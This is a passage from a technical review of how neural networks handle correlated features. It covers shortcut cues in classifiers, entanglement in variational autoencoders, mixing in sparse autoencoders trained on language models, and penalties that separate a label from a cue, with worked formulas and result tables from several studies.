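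Whitening removes this preference by centring the features, removing the correlations between them and scaling them to equal variance. In a synthetic test, Holstege and colleagues used 1,000 training examples in which the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature. They varied the number of noise features and tested the classifier on data in which the cue and label were uncorrelated. After whitening, the classifier was almost always right, even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. An ordinary classifier got worse as noise features were added, because it used them to memorise the examples in which the cue and label disagreed.

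They also report gains on standard benchmarks, including when they combined whitening with last-layer retraining. Whitening needs no labels for the cue, but with few examples it can greatly magnify uninformative directions, so they adjust their variance estimates.

A probe that works in one context may also fail in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how training aligns the direction for shape among red objects with the direction for shape among blue ones. They measure the alignment by its cosine, α. A probe fitted only on red objects then has an error rate on blue ones of about

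Φ(−*k*α),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *k* is half the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the spread of the blue objects along the probe's direction. With *k* = 2, the error is 2.3% if the directions are parallel, but 11.5% if α = 0.6.

For a simplified linear network, they derive the alignment at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)).

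*ν*ₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and *ν*ᵧ is the same measure for the targets the network learns to produce. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If the targets specify shape and colour separately, *ν*ᵧ is 0 and the directions should become parallel.

In a deep convolutional network trained on 3D Shapes, the alignment did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. The theory assumes that the four combinations of two shapes and two colours are equally common, so it does not predict how a spurious correlation would affect the alignment. It still shows why researchers should test a shape probe on colours that were not used to fit it.

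### When the core feature survives

Conditions are most favourable for representing the core feature when it predicts the label reliably and the training set contains some conflicting examples. For the joined images, including those with cars and trucks, it was enough for 1% of the training examples to conflict. BiasedMNIST also meets these conditions, so networks trained on it probably represent digits better than their accuracy on conflicting images suggests.

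If the correlation is perfect, whether the network still represents the core feature depends on how hard that feature is to learn compared with the cue, and on what the network learned earlier. The 7s and 9s could still be decoded from the network's representation, but cars and trucks barely could. Pretraining can supply features that the network is unlikely to learn from the biased data, as it probably did for the birds.

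Conflicting examples may not be enough for a network to learn the core feature if that feature is unreliable. In Hermann and Lampinen's lists, the network failed to learn a hard feature that was right 90% of the time, although many examples conflicted with the cue. The digit in the 2019 coloured MNIST is also unreliable, but it is much easier to recognise than the hard feature in the lists, and using it alongside colour lowers the training loss, as calculated earlier. None of these experiments probed networks trained on the 2019 task, so they do not show how well such networks represent the digit.

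## What happens to unsupervised representations when factors are correlated?

The networks in the earlier sections learned from labels, but a network can also learn from images alone, by compressing each image into a few numbers and reconstructing it from them. Without labels there is no core feature or cue, so researchers instead test whether each factor of variation is encoded in its own number. If two factors are strongly correlated in the training images, the network usually mixes them in the same numbers, though a few labels are often enough to separate them.

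### The variational autoencoder

Most of this research uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each of, say, ten latent dimensions. The program then draws a value for each dimension from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from these values. Training maximises the average over all images of

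log *p*(*x* | *z*) − β × KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image *x* from the latent values *z*. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the encoder's distribution for that image, *q*(*z* | *x*), is from the prior *p*(*z*), a distribution of latent values that the researcher fixes in advance. The usual prior makes every dimension an independent standard normal variable. To generate a new image, one draws values from the prior and passes them to the decoder.

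For a dimension with mean μ and spread *s*, the penalty is ½(μ² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²). A dimension that carries no information about the image has μ = 0 and *s* = 1, so its penalty is zero. One that encodes a property precisely, with *s* = 0.1, has an average penalty of about 2.3. The model therefore uses a dimension only if doing so improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty.

The penalty also pushes the latent dimensions to be independent across the whole data set. Researchers hoped that each dimension would then encode one factor, since the factors in sets like 3D Shapes are independent too. To strengthen this pressure, β-VAE raises β from its original value of 1, while FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a separate penalty on dependence between dimensions.

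### Independence does not fix the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that independence is not enough, a result they first published in 2019. Suppose a model encodes size in *z*₁ and orientation in *z*₂, both independent standard normal variables. Now define

*w*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *w*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

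The variables in *w* are also independent standard normals, but each depends on both size and orientation. A decoder that first converts *w* back to *z* produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities, so the two models cannot be told apart from any number of unlabelled images. The theorem shows that for every continuous prior with independent dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to mix all the dimensions without changing their distribution. This holds even for uniform variables, where a simple rotation would not work.

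The theorem is about arbitrary models and data. A real network might happen to be biased towards the right axes, and Locatello and colleagues argue that unsupervised disentanglement depends on such inductive biases and on data that suit them. They trained more than 14,000 models with six methods on eight data sets to find out whether existing methods have suitable biases. The random seed and settings such as β seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models disentangled the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels.

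### Why correlated factors favour mixing

When factors are independent, a disentangled model and one that mixes the factors can fit the data equally well. Träuble and colleagues argue that when factors are correlated, the mixed model fits better. If one latent dimension encodes only size and another only orientation, a model with an independent prior generates small objects at high orientations as often as at low ones. If the training set has almost no small objects at high orientations, the model assigns them too much probability and has less left for the images that do occur.

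Their proof also gives the size of this loss. The average log-likelihood of a disentangled model falls short of the best possible value by the KL divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the one the model implies. A disentangled model implies independent factors, so the shortfall is at least the mutual information between them, meaning the information that one factor gives about the other. For two normally distributed factors with correlation ρ, this is

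−½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits per image.

In the 3D Shapes training sets with σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the correlations between size and orientation are 0.81, 0.45 and 0.19. The formula gives 0.77, 0.16 and 0.03 bits. These figures are rough because the factors are not normally distributed, but they suggest that a model gains little from mixing weakly correlated factors.

A mixed model avoids the loss. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two factors, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and define

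*u* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/√(2(1 + ρ)) and *v* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/√(2(1 − ρ)).

If the factors are normally distributed, *u* and *v* are independent standard normal variables, so a decoder given independent draws of *u* and *v* reproduces the correlation between *c*₁ and *c*₂. One dimension gives the position along the diagonal where most of the data lie, and the other gives the distance from it.

The formal result is that a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if it is entangled. A model counts as disentangled here only if each latent dimension changes with exactly one factor. The proof assumes that the prior is fixed and its dimensions are independent, that the true factors are dependent, and that some smooth, invertible function turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. It also assumes that each image determines its factors and that the model has correctly learned how the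 factors produce an image, so the model can be wrong only about how often the factors occur together.

Real experiments meet these assumptions only approximately. 3D Shapes has eight sizes and 15 orientations instead of continuous values, and a VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the likelihood. Träuble and colleagues therefore claim only that such methods may be biased against disentanglement. The argument also depends on a prior with independent dimensions. A model whose prior allowed correlated dimensions could be disentangled and still fit the data perfectly.

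A mixed model is adequate for generating more images like those in the training set. Träuble and colleagues want the factors separated for other purposes. A separated representation should still be meaningful when the correlation changes, and it lets a user alter one factor alone. It could also help keep a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, from influencing decisions about something correlated with it.

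### What the trained models encode

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. For each training set, they trained 180 models, using six methods with six settings each and five random seeds. They then scored how strongly each pair of factors was entangled.

1. They trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latent dimensions, and recorded how much each dimension contributed to each prediction.
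2. They linked every factor to every dimension, with this contribution as the strength of the link.
3. They removed all links below a threshold and raised the threshold until the two factors were no longer connected. The score is the threshold at which this happens.

For example, if a single dimension connects size and orientation, with a strength of 0.6 for size and 0.4 for orientation, the score is 0.4. The table shows averages over the 180 models.

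| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3D Shapes: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the two arm movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
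| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On 3D Shapes, entanglement rises steadily with the correlation and is confined to the correlated pair. The two training sets with correlated object colours gave similar scores at σ = 0.2: 0.29 for colour and size, and 0.25 for colour and orientation. None of the six methods prevented the entanglement. FactorVAE, which explicitly penalises dependence between dimensions, scored only 0.03 for size and orientation without correlation, but 0.48 at σ = 0.2, the highest of all the methods. The theory predicts this, because a method can make its dimensions independent only by mixing the correlated factors.

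The effect is much smaller on dSprites and MPI3D. One likely reason is that these models separate the factors of both datasets poorly even when the factors are uncorrelated. For β-VAE trained on uncorrelated data, Roth and colleagues report median disentanglement scores of 32 out of 100 on dSprites and 26 on MPI3D, compared with 71 on 3D Shapes.

Symmetry may also affect the results on dSprites. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) notes that each shape in this set has a different rotational symmetry. A square looks the same after every quarter turn and an ellipse after every half turn. At σ = 0.2, the rotations at a given position have a spread of about 72 degrees, so for squares and ellipses much of the correlation is invisible in the images.

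The size of the effect also depends on the measure. When Träuble and colleagues based the link strengths on mutual information instead of decision trees, the dSprites score rose from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2. The score rose less on 3D Shapes, from 0.17 to 0.28, and the increase on MPI3D was again small, from 0.49 to 0.54.

To see what the latent dimensions encode, the researchers varied one at a time and looked at the decoded images. In strongly correlated 3D Shapes models, two dimensions typically changed both size and orientation. One changed them together, from small objects at low orientations to large objects at high ones. The other changed them in opposite directions, usually only within the narrow range found in the training data. These two dimensions are the *u* and *v* of the calculation above. In the best model trained at σ = 0.7, no dimension visibly mixed the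 two factors.

The likelihood alone does not explain this choice of axes, since rotating *u* and *v* would give another pair of independent variables. Träuble and colleagues cite Rolinek and colleagues (2019), who showed that the standard encoder favours directions similar to those of principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The encoder does this because it gives each dimension its own spread.

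### How overall scores hide a mixed pair

Researchers usually report one disentanglement score for a whole representation. Träuble and colleagues calculated several of these scores for their models and found no clear trend with correlation strength, whether they evaluated on correlated or uncorrelated images.

The DCI disentanglement score, which Roth and colleagues also use, shows how this can happen. It starts from the same contributions of latent dimensions to predictions. For each dimension, one divides the contributions by their sum to obtain shares *P*₁ to *P*ₖ for the *K* factors, and calculates

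1 + Σ *P*ⱼ log_*K*(*P*ⱼ).

A dimension's score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is the average of the dimensions' scores, weighted by how useful each dimension is.

Suppose four dimensions each encode one of the six factors of 3D Shapes, while two others mix size and orientation equally. The first four score 1 each and the other two score 0.61 each, so the average is 0.87. A complete failure to separate one pair lowers the average by only 0.13, a drop that variation between random seeds can easily hide. If we evaluate the same two dimensions on size and orientation alone, *K* is 2 and the score is 0.

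When Träuble and colleagues restricted the evaluation to the correlated pair, DCI did reveal the entanglement, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none. Some of them cannot detect this kind of mixing. The BetaVAE score uses a linear classifier to identify which factor the researchers held fixed, so it would give a perfect result to a linear mixture of the true factors. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, scores for pairs also located a failure of a β-VAE on dSprites that was not visible in the overall score.

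### Entangled models can still encode unusual combinations

A mixed representation does not necessarily lose information. Träuble and colleagues tested the 3D Shapes model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 on six images with combinations of size and orientation that were practically absent from training. The model reconstructed the images correctly, and when the researchers varied the dimensions for the other factors, the decoded images changed as expected.

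They also plotted the two mixed dimensions against each other. In the region covered by the training data, the lines of equal size and equal orientation formed a slanted grid, and the unusual images fell roughly where they would if the grid continued in straight lines. In the simple model with ρ = 0.81, an object two standard deviations below average in size and two above average in orientation has *v* ≈ −6.5. The prior practically never produces a value this extreme, so the decoder has to extrapolate.

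In terms of the cow and camel example, this representation resembles (*s* + *b*, *s* − *b*), from which both properties can be recovered, rather than the single number *s* + *b*. The evidence comes from one model chosen for its high score and a few trained with correlated colours, so it shows that entangled models can extrapolate this way but not how often they do.

### Separating the factors with labels or pairs

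If the model has mixed two factors without losing either, a small amount of labelled data should be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues use the labels to find the two latent dimensions that contribute most to predicting the correlated factors. They then fit a linear regression with only six coefficients from these two dimensions to the two factors, and replace the dimensions' values with its predictions.

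| Labelled images | Score at σ = 0.2 | Score at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A hundred labels work nearly as well as 10,000, although at σ = 0.2 the correlated pair remains about twice as entangled as the others. The method works only if someone knows which factors are correlated. It also fails if the factors are mixed across more than two dimensions, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. For such cases the researchers replaced the regression with a small neural network and used 1,000 labelled images in which the factors were independent. The score for colour and size fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and orientation fell only from 0.25 to 0.20.

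Another remedy, which needs no labels, is to train the model on pairs of images that differ in a single unidentified factor. The model compares the two encodings, estimates which latent dimension has changed, and gives both images the average value on every other dimension. This penalises mixing, because a change in size alone alters both *u* and *v* in a model that mixes factors, but only one dimension in a disentangled model.

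Models trained on such pairs often reached a perfect DCI score on 3D Shapes, however strong the correlation, even though the pairs came from the correlated data. When size changed between two images, the new size still had to fit the correlation with orientation, so the change was usually small. A further 1,020 models, trained on pairs in which a correlated factor could sometimes change more freely, gave similar results.

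The pairs are hard to obtain. Successive video frames of a moving robot arm might provide them, since much of the scene stays the same between frames. But nobody can photograph the same person with only their sex or ethnicity changed, and these are among the attributes for which separation matters most.

### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Roth and colleagues drop the requirement that latent dimensions be independent and require only a factorised support, meaning that every pair of values must be possible, however rare. The latent dimensions can then stay correlated, so the model no longer has to mix the factors to remove the correlation.

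To turn this into a training penalty, they take the encodings of a batch of images and consider two dimensions at a time. They form every combination of a value from the first dimension with a value from the second, find the distance from each combination to the nearest real encoding, and keep the largest distance. The penalty is the sum of these largest distances over all pairs of dimensions. A reconstruction term keeps the model from reducing the penalty to zero by giving every image the same encoding.

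For the cows and camels, the representation (*s*, *b*) puts the four kinds of image at the corners of a square. Every combination of values is one of these corners, so the penalty is 0. In (*s* + *b*, *s* − *b*), the encodings are (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0). The combination (2, 2) is 2 away from the nearest encoding, so the penalty is 2. The fact that 95% of the images are aligned doesn't change either penalty, provided that all four kinds appear.

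A small batch may not contain the unusual combinations of factors. If 2.5% of the images show cows on sand, about one in five batches of 64 images contains none, and the disentangled representation then gets a penalty too. With more factors and stronger correlations, any given batch will lack most of the unusual combinations.

The table gives median DCI scores, out of 100, for models trained on correlated versions of 3D Shapes and tested on uncorrelated images. The correlated pairs have σ = 0.1 and the shared confounder σ = 0.2.

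| Correlation in training | β-VAE | Support penalty without the prior | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Shared confounder | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

The penalty improves the score in every row, most with the shared confounder, but it does not remove the effect of the correlations. With three correlated pairs, the score is still little more than half the score without correlation. The β-VAE's score hardly changes when one pair is correlated, as we would expect if the average hides a single mixed pair. The penalty also improved the scores on dSprites and MPI3D, but they stayed low. With one correlated pair, they rose from 9.5 to 19.7 and from 20.5 to 28.4 respectively.

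The impossibility theorem still applies when the support is required to be factorised. For uniformly distributed factors, its mixing functions map the square of possible values onto itself, so the mixed dimensions also have a factorised support. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on the inductive biases of the encoder and decoder. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2022) independently derived the same criterion from a causal definition. Under this definition, latent dimensions should represent features that do not cause one another but may be correlated. They prove that a factorised support can identify the representation under additional conditions, including a bounded range of values.

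Later work has kept the assumption but changed the training. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, exchange some latent values between two images and decode the result. They train the model so that the new image is realistic according to a separate, pretrained image generator, and so that encoding it recovers the exchanged values. For separating properties such as colour, they report the best DCI scores among the methods they compared, but their use of a pretrained generator makes a direct comparison with Roth and colleagues' work difficult.

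If some factors belong together, a model could also keep them in one group. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) tests this on 805 images of a square whose horizontal and vertical positions depend on each other but not on its size. β-TCVAE, which requires all dimensions to be independent, mixed size with location, so the correlation between the two positions also damaged the encoding of size. The proposed method requires independence only between groups of dimensions and should put location in one group and size in the other. It does not try to separate horizontal from vertical position, and the user must choose the number and size of the groups.

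### Sparse autoencoders

A similar problem arises with sparse autoencoders trained on language models. These networks approximate each internal activation of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, controlled by one latent unit, stands for a single concept. Sparse autoencoders have no independent prior, but limiting the size of the dictionary or the number of active units can have a similar effect.

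*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with two orthogonal artificial features and an autoencoder with one latent unit. In one example, the first feature occurs alone in 30% of the inputs and with the second in another 10%. The average squared error is 0.10 if the unit represents only the first feature, but falls to 0.07 if the unit points about 17 degrees towards the second. The unit therefore learns a mixture, just as the VAE learned the diagonal. When the features were negatively correlated, the unit included a negative component of the second feature.

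With two units, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly, so correlation alone did not cause the mixing. But the dictionaries used for real language models are probably always too small. Chanin and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, by adding 64 units to a trained autoencoder and measuring how far the existing units moved along the new directions. Mixing by this measure decreased as dictionaries grew but was still present with 65,536 units.

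Allowing too few active units has the same effect even when the dictionary is large enough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained an autoencoder limited to five active units on data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true features. As with the disentangled VAE, the correct solution scores worse on the training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that training will move away from the correct solution even if it starts there. With 11 active units, the autoencoder recovered the true features despite their correlations.

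These toy models are very small, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features with correlations and a hierarchy. It scored how well each latent unit detected its feature with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised linear probes on the more frequent features. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction but slightly lowered the F1 score, as the smaller experiments would suggest. Nobody knows how strongly the features of a real language model are correlated, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

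Sparse autoencoders can also fail to recover features that are uncorrelated. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of the four types tested explained 71% of the variance in artificial data with independent features but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features.

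## Does separating the label from the cue protect a classifier?

Without labels, a penalty on dependence between latent dimensions leads a model to mix correlated factors. If the training images have labels for the cue as well as the core feature, researchers can give each property its own part of the representation, a design known as subspace splitting. An encoder might turn each picture of a cow or camel into four numbers, with the pair *z*₁ reserved for the animal and the pair *z*₂ for the background. Training then minimises

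½(*L*₁ + *L*₂) + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

where *L*₁ is the error of a linear classifier that predicts the animal from *z*₁, and *L*₂ is the error of another that predicts the background from *z*₂. *D* measures how strongly the two subspaces depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, *z*₁ could contain the background too, and the animal classifier could use it as a shortcut.

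Adversarial removal uses a single representation, from which one classifier learns to predict the animal and another the background. The encoder is trained to minimise *L*₁ − λ*L*₂, where *L*₁ is the animal classifier's loss and *L*₂ is the background classifier's. Ideally, the representation then contains information about the animal but none about the background.

### Why accurate subspaces cannot be independent

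Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, object that the penalty asks for something impossible when the two labels are correlated. Suppose that both labels are balanced and agree in 95% of the training images. The information they share is

1 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.71 bits,

out of a maximum of 1 bit. If *z*₁ identifies the animal and *z*₂ identifies the background, the two subspaces must share at least 0.71 bits as well. Forcing them to share nothing means that at least one of them loses information about its own label.

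The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose *z*₂ identifies the background perfectly and *z*₁ is independent of it. Any prediction made from *z*₁ agrees with the background half the time. The animal and background are mismatched in only 5% of the images, so the prediction can be right about the animal in at most 55%. Adversarial removal has the same ceiling on these data if it removes all information about the background.

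Funke and colleagues therefore require independence only once one of the labels is known:

*I*(*z*₁; *z*₂ | *s*₁) = 0 and *I*(*z*₁; *z*₂ | *s*₂) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two labels. Among pictures of cows, *z*₁ should give no information about *z*₂, and the same should hold among pictures with grass. This permits the 0.71 bits that come from the labels themselves, but no further link between the subspaces.

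They compare the two requirements in a linear problem with an exact solution. Two quantities, *s*₁ and *s*₂, have variance 1 and correlation 0.8 in training. The model has to estimate both from noisy measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The table shows how much of their variance the estimates explain. The last column is calculated from the same model.

| Requirement | Estimate of *s*₁ | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
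|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares only | 0.81*x*₁ + 0.14*x*₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Independent subspaces | 1.07*x*₁ − 0.46*x*₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Conditionally independent subspaces | Uses *x*₁ only | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Least squares uses *x*₂ to compensate for the noise in *x*₁, which helps only while the correlation lasts. Full independence does worse at every correlation, because subtracting *x*₂ removes part of *s*₁ along with it. Conditional independence costs one percentage point in training and makes the estimate immune to the shift. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but the percentages require 0.1.)

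Without noise, least squares would use *x*₁ alone and no penalty would be necessary. The linear model therefore explains why a classifier relies on a cue to compensate for a noisy core feature. It does not explain simplicity bias, which can lead a network to ignore a core feature even when it is noise-free.

### A conditional penalty on images

For images, Funke and colleagues enforce conditional independence by shuffling. They take the cow pictures in a batch, keep each picture's *z*₁, and shuffle the *z*₂ values among them. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. They repeat this for the camels, and then for each type of background with the roles of the subspaces reversed.

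The discriminator cannot use the fact that 95% of the cows stand on grass, because this is true both before and after the exchange. It can only use an additional link, such as a difference in *z*₁ between cows on grass and cows on sand. An unconditional penalty shuffles the whole batch, which pairs many cows with sand, so the discriminator can detect the correlation between the labels themselves.

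The first experiment used pairs of MNIST digits, each a 3 or an 8, that usually matched in training. Grey patches hid parts of the digits because ordinary training already did well without them. When the correlation changed at test time, ordinary training and the unconditional penalty both lost accuracy, while the conditional penalty gave much more stable results.

The second test used the CelebA photographs of celebrities, sampled so that sex and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group and an average that weights the groups equally.

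| | Unsmiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Unsmiling men (rare) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 | 22.8 |
| Unconditional penalty | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 | 22.3 |
| Conditional penalty | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 | 15.5 |

The unconditional penalty reduced errors in the rare groups but increased them in the common ones, so the average error hardly changed. The theory predicts this loss of accuracy. The conditional penalty lowered the average error by about seven points, but it did not remove the effect of the correlation, since the error for unsmiling men was still almost three times that for smiling men.

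The method works only for properties with discrete values, and it needs more computation as the number of properties and values grows. Someone must also know which correlation to discount. But the method does not need every label. When Funke and colleagues removed many of the labels, the conditional penalty still did better than the alternatives under a correlation shift.

### Digits, X-rays and eye scans

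Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several penalties on three data sets. In each, they selected the training images so that 95% were aligned and the two labels were roughly balanced.

| Images | Label to predict | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9) | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | The patient's sex |
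| Cross-sectional scans of the retina | Deposits known as drusen | A filter that removes a narrow band of fine detail |

Of the three cues, only the patient's sex occurs naturally. The filter is artificial, and the thin and thick digits come from Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with digitally altered strokes. The encoder produced four numbers, two for each subspace. Müller and Berens trained every method five times on different splits of the data and tested it on the original test set, a balanced test set and an inverted test set in which only 5% of the images were aligned.

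They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 100% and guessing gives 50%, regardless of the threshold for a positive answer. A classifier that used only the cue would have an AUROC of 95% on images with the training mix, 50% on the balanced set and 5% on the inverted one.

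Besides ordinary training, they tested rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations until the label and cue are uncorrelated. They also tested adversarial removal and three penalties for split subspaces. Distance correlation measures whether images that are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂. The mutual-information penalty, MINE, trains an extra network to distinguish real pairs of *z*₁ and *z*₂ from shuffled ones. The third uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions. These are the AUROCs on the inverted test sets.

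| Method | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Adversarial removal | 96 | 64 | 93 |
| Adversarial removal with rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |
| Mutual information with rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 |
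| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 |
| MMD with rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 |

Ordinary training scored much better on the balanced sets, with 95 for the digits, 79 for the X-rays and 92 for the eye scans. It scored 46 on the inverted X-rays, still far above the 5 for a classifier that used only the cue, so the network had learned something about the disease.

Rebalancing alone gives most of the improvement, without separating the label from the cue. On the digits and X-rays, it came within a point of the best method. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation raised the score from 90 to 98, but the score for rebalancing alone had a standard deviation of 9 points across the five runs. Müller and Berens conclude that the combination is stronger and more robust than rebalancing alone, but the evidence comes mainly from one data set with an artificial cue.

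The benefit also depended on how strong the correlation was. On the digits, no method did substantially better than ordinary training until more than 85% of the training images were aligned, but on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the digits and up to 50 on the eye scans.

### A cue that stays readable

Müller and Berens also checked whether the label's subspace still contained the cue. They predicted the cue for each image from its 30 nearest neighbours in *z*₁, using balanced test images, so 50% accuracy means the cue could not be predicted better than chance.

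| Method | Digits | X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial removal | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| MMD with rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% |

On the digits, rebalancing had an AUROC of 97 and the mutual-information penalty had one of 98. Stroke thickness could be read 84% of the time after rebalancing, but not at all with the penalty. MMD with rebalancing also had an AUROC of 97, even though thickness could be read almost perfectly from *z*₁. The two numbers in *z*₁ can hold both the label and the cue, and the classifier only needs to ignore the direction of the cue, as with the disentangled representation of cows and camels.

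A classifier can therefore make robust predictions even if its representation still contains the cue. Removing the cue matters more if someone later fits a new classifier to the same representation using biased data, or if the representation should not reveal a patient's sex. In those cases, a good AUROC on an inverted test set is not enough to show that the cue is gone.

The poor separation under MMD probably comes from the formula that Müller and Berens published, which compares the distribution of *z*₁ with that of *z*₂ and does not measure dependence. The penalty would be zero for two identical copies of one subspace but positive for two independent subspaces with different distributions. If the code follows the formula, training pushes *z*₁ and *z*₂ towards similar distributions, and the result is not evidence against separation itself. Müller and Berens suggest instead that the measure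 is sensitive to the distribution of the features.

### Does the objection explain these results?

The results for distance correlation fit Funke and colleagues' argument. When 95% of the images are aligned, the penalty conflicts with accurate prediction, and it raised the X-ray AUROC only from 46 to 49. Rebalancing removes the correlation between the labels, so the subspaces can be both accurate and independent, and the score rose to 85. Rebalancing also raised the X-ray score for adversarial removal, from 64 to 72, but it made almost no difference to that method on the other two data sets.

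The success of the mutual-information penalty is harder to explain, because the penalty was unconditional and the training data were correlated. It still scored 98, 85 and 97, and it made the cue unreadable from *z*₁ on balanced images.

The subspaces cannot have been independent in the training data. For the digits, *z*₁ predicted the label correctly for 90% of the balanced test images, and *z*₂ predicted the cue correctly for all of them. Even if all the errors were on aligned images, *z*₁ would predict the label correctly for 81% of images in the training mix, well above the 55% maximum for independent subspaces. The penalty must have reduced the dependence without eliminating it.

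That may be exactly what a classifier needs. If each subspace identifies its own label perfectly, the mutual information between them can be written as

*I*(*z*₁; *z*₂) = *I*(*s*₁; *s*₂) + *I*(*s*₁; *z*₂ | *s*₂) + *I*(*z*₁; *z*₂ | *s*₁).

The first term is the unavoidable 0.71 bits. The second is the information *z*₂ contains about the label beyond what the cue provides, and the third is the information the subspaces share among images with the same label. The second and third terms can't be negative, so the lowest possible total is 0.71 bits. Both of Funke and colleagues' conditions hold at this minimum. An unconditional penalty can therefore lead to conditionally independent subspaces, as long as the classification error has enough weight to keep the predictions accurate. Too much weight on the penalty reduces accuracy, as it did on CelebA.

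This explanation is only a possibility. Funke and colleagues point out that MINE estimates a lower bound on mutual information, and that reducing this bound need not reduce the mutual information itself. MINE also trained for 4,451 passes through the digits, compared with 536 for distance correlation. The MINE run took 501 minutes, while distance correlation with rebalancing took three. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the measure or the amount of training made the difference. Müller and Berens did not test a conditional penalty, which would be the most direct check. They also did not test multiple cues at once or larger subspaces.

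### Leakage between named concepts

Concept bottleneck models also try to separate properties by supervision. They first predict a list of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and size, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. A user can inspect the concepts and correct a wrong one. The separation fails if the predicted value for one concept also contains information about something else, a problem researchers call leakage.

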